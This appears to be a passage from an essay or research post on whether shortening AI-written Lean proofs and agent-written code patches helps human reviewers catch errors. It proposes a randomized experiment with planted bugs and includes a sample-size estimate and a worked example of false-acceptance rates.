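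Many people may gain little from reading a formal proof of any length. *LeanSide* (2026) showed 23 students the Lean code behind feedback on their own proofs, and 20 said it gave them no further information they needed. The other three found the comments useful. One learned from them that Lean had accepted a step for the trivial reason that both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had intended. Mathematicians who turned AI-written Lean proofs into a paper, *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), had to reconstruct the ideas before they could decide which details to leave out.

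Shortening a proof also does little for someone who only wants to confirm what the theorem states. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calculates that people needed to read only 0.26% of the Lean code in the ten proofs OpenAI released in August 2026. Cutting the rest in half would not reduce the amount they needed to read.

### The missing experiment with reviewers

None of these experiments measured how often people accept wrong outputs before and after reduction. Researchers could measure this by taking real patches written by agents and making a reduced version of each. They would plant the same bug in code that the two versions share, and keep a correct copy of each version. Each reviewer would see at most one of a patch's four copies, chosen at random. All reviewers would have the same time limit, such as ten minutes, and the researchers would record each verdict,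 the reason for it and the time taken.

Researchers would need to measure how often reviewers approve wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. If reviewers of the reduced patches approved fewer wrong ones and just as many correct ones, reduction would have made errors easier to catch. If they approved fewer of both, they might only have become more suspicious, perhaps because the tests and comments were gone. A third version that removed the unneeded code but kept the tests and comments would help separate these explanations. The reviewers' recorded reasons would show whether they had found the planted bug or rejected the patch for something else.

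Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers would need roughly 390 reviews of faulty patches in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false acceptance from 50% to 40%. With an equal number of reviews of correct patches, two versions would take about 260 hours at ten minutes per review. The experiment would need somewhat more reviews than this, because verdicts from the same person tend to be alike.

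Planted bugs would show only the benefits of reduction, so the researchers would also need to count the errors it introduces. Suppose 10 of 100 patches are wrong and reviewers approve 5 of them, a false acceptance rate of 50%. If reduction lowers that rate to 40% but breaks another 10 patches, reviewers approve 8 of the 20 wrong patches, which is more than before even though they catch a larger share.
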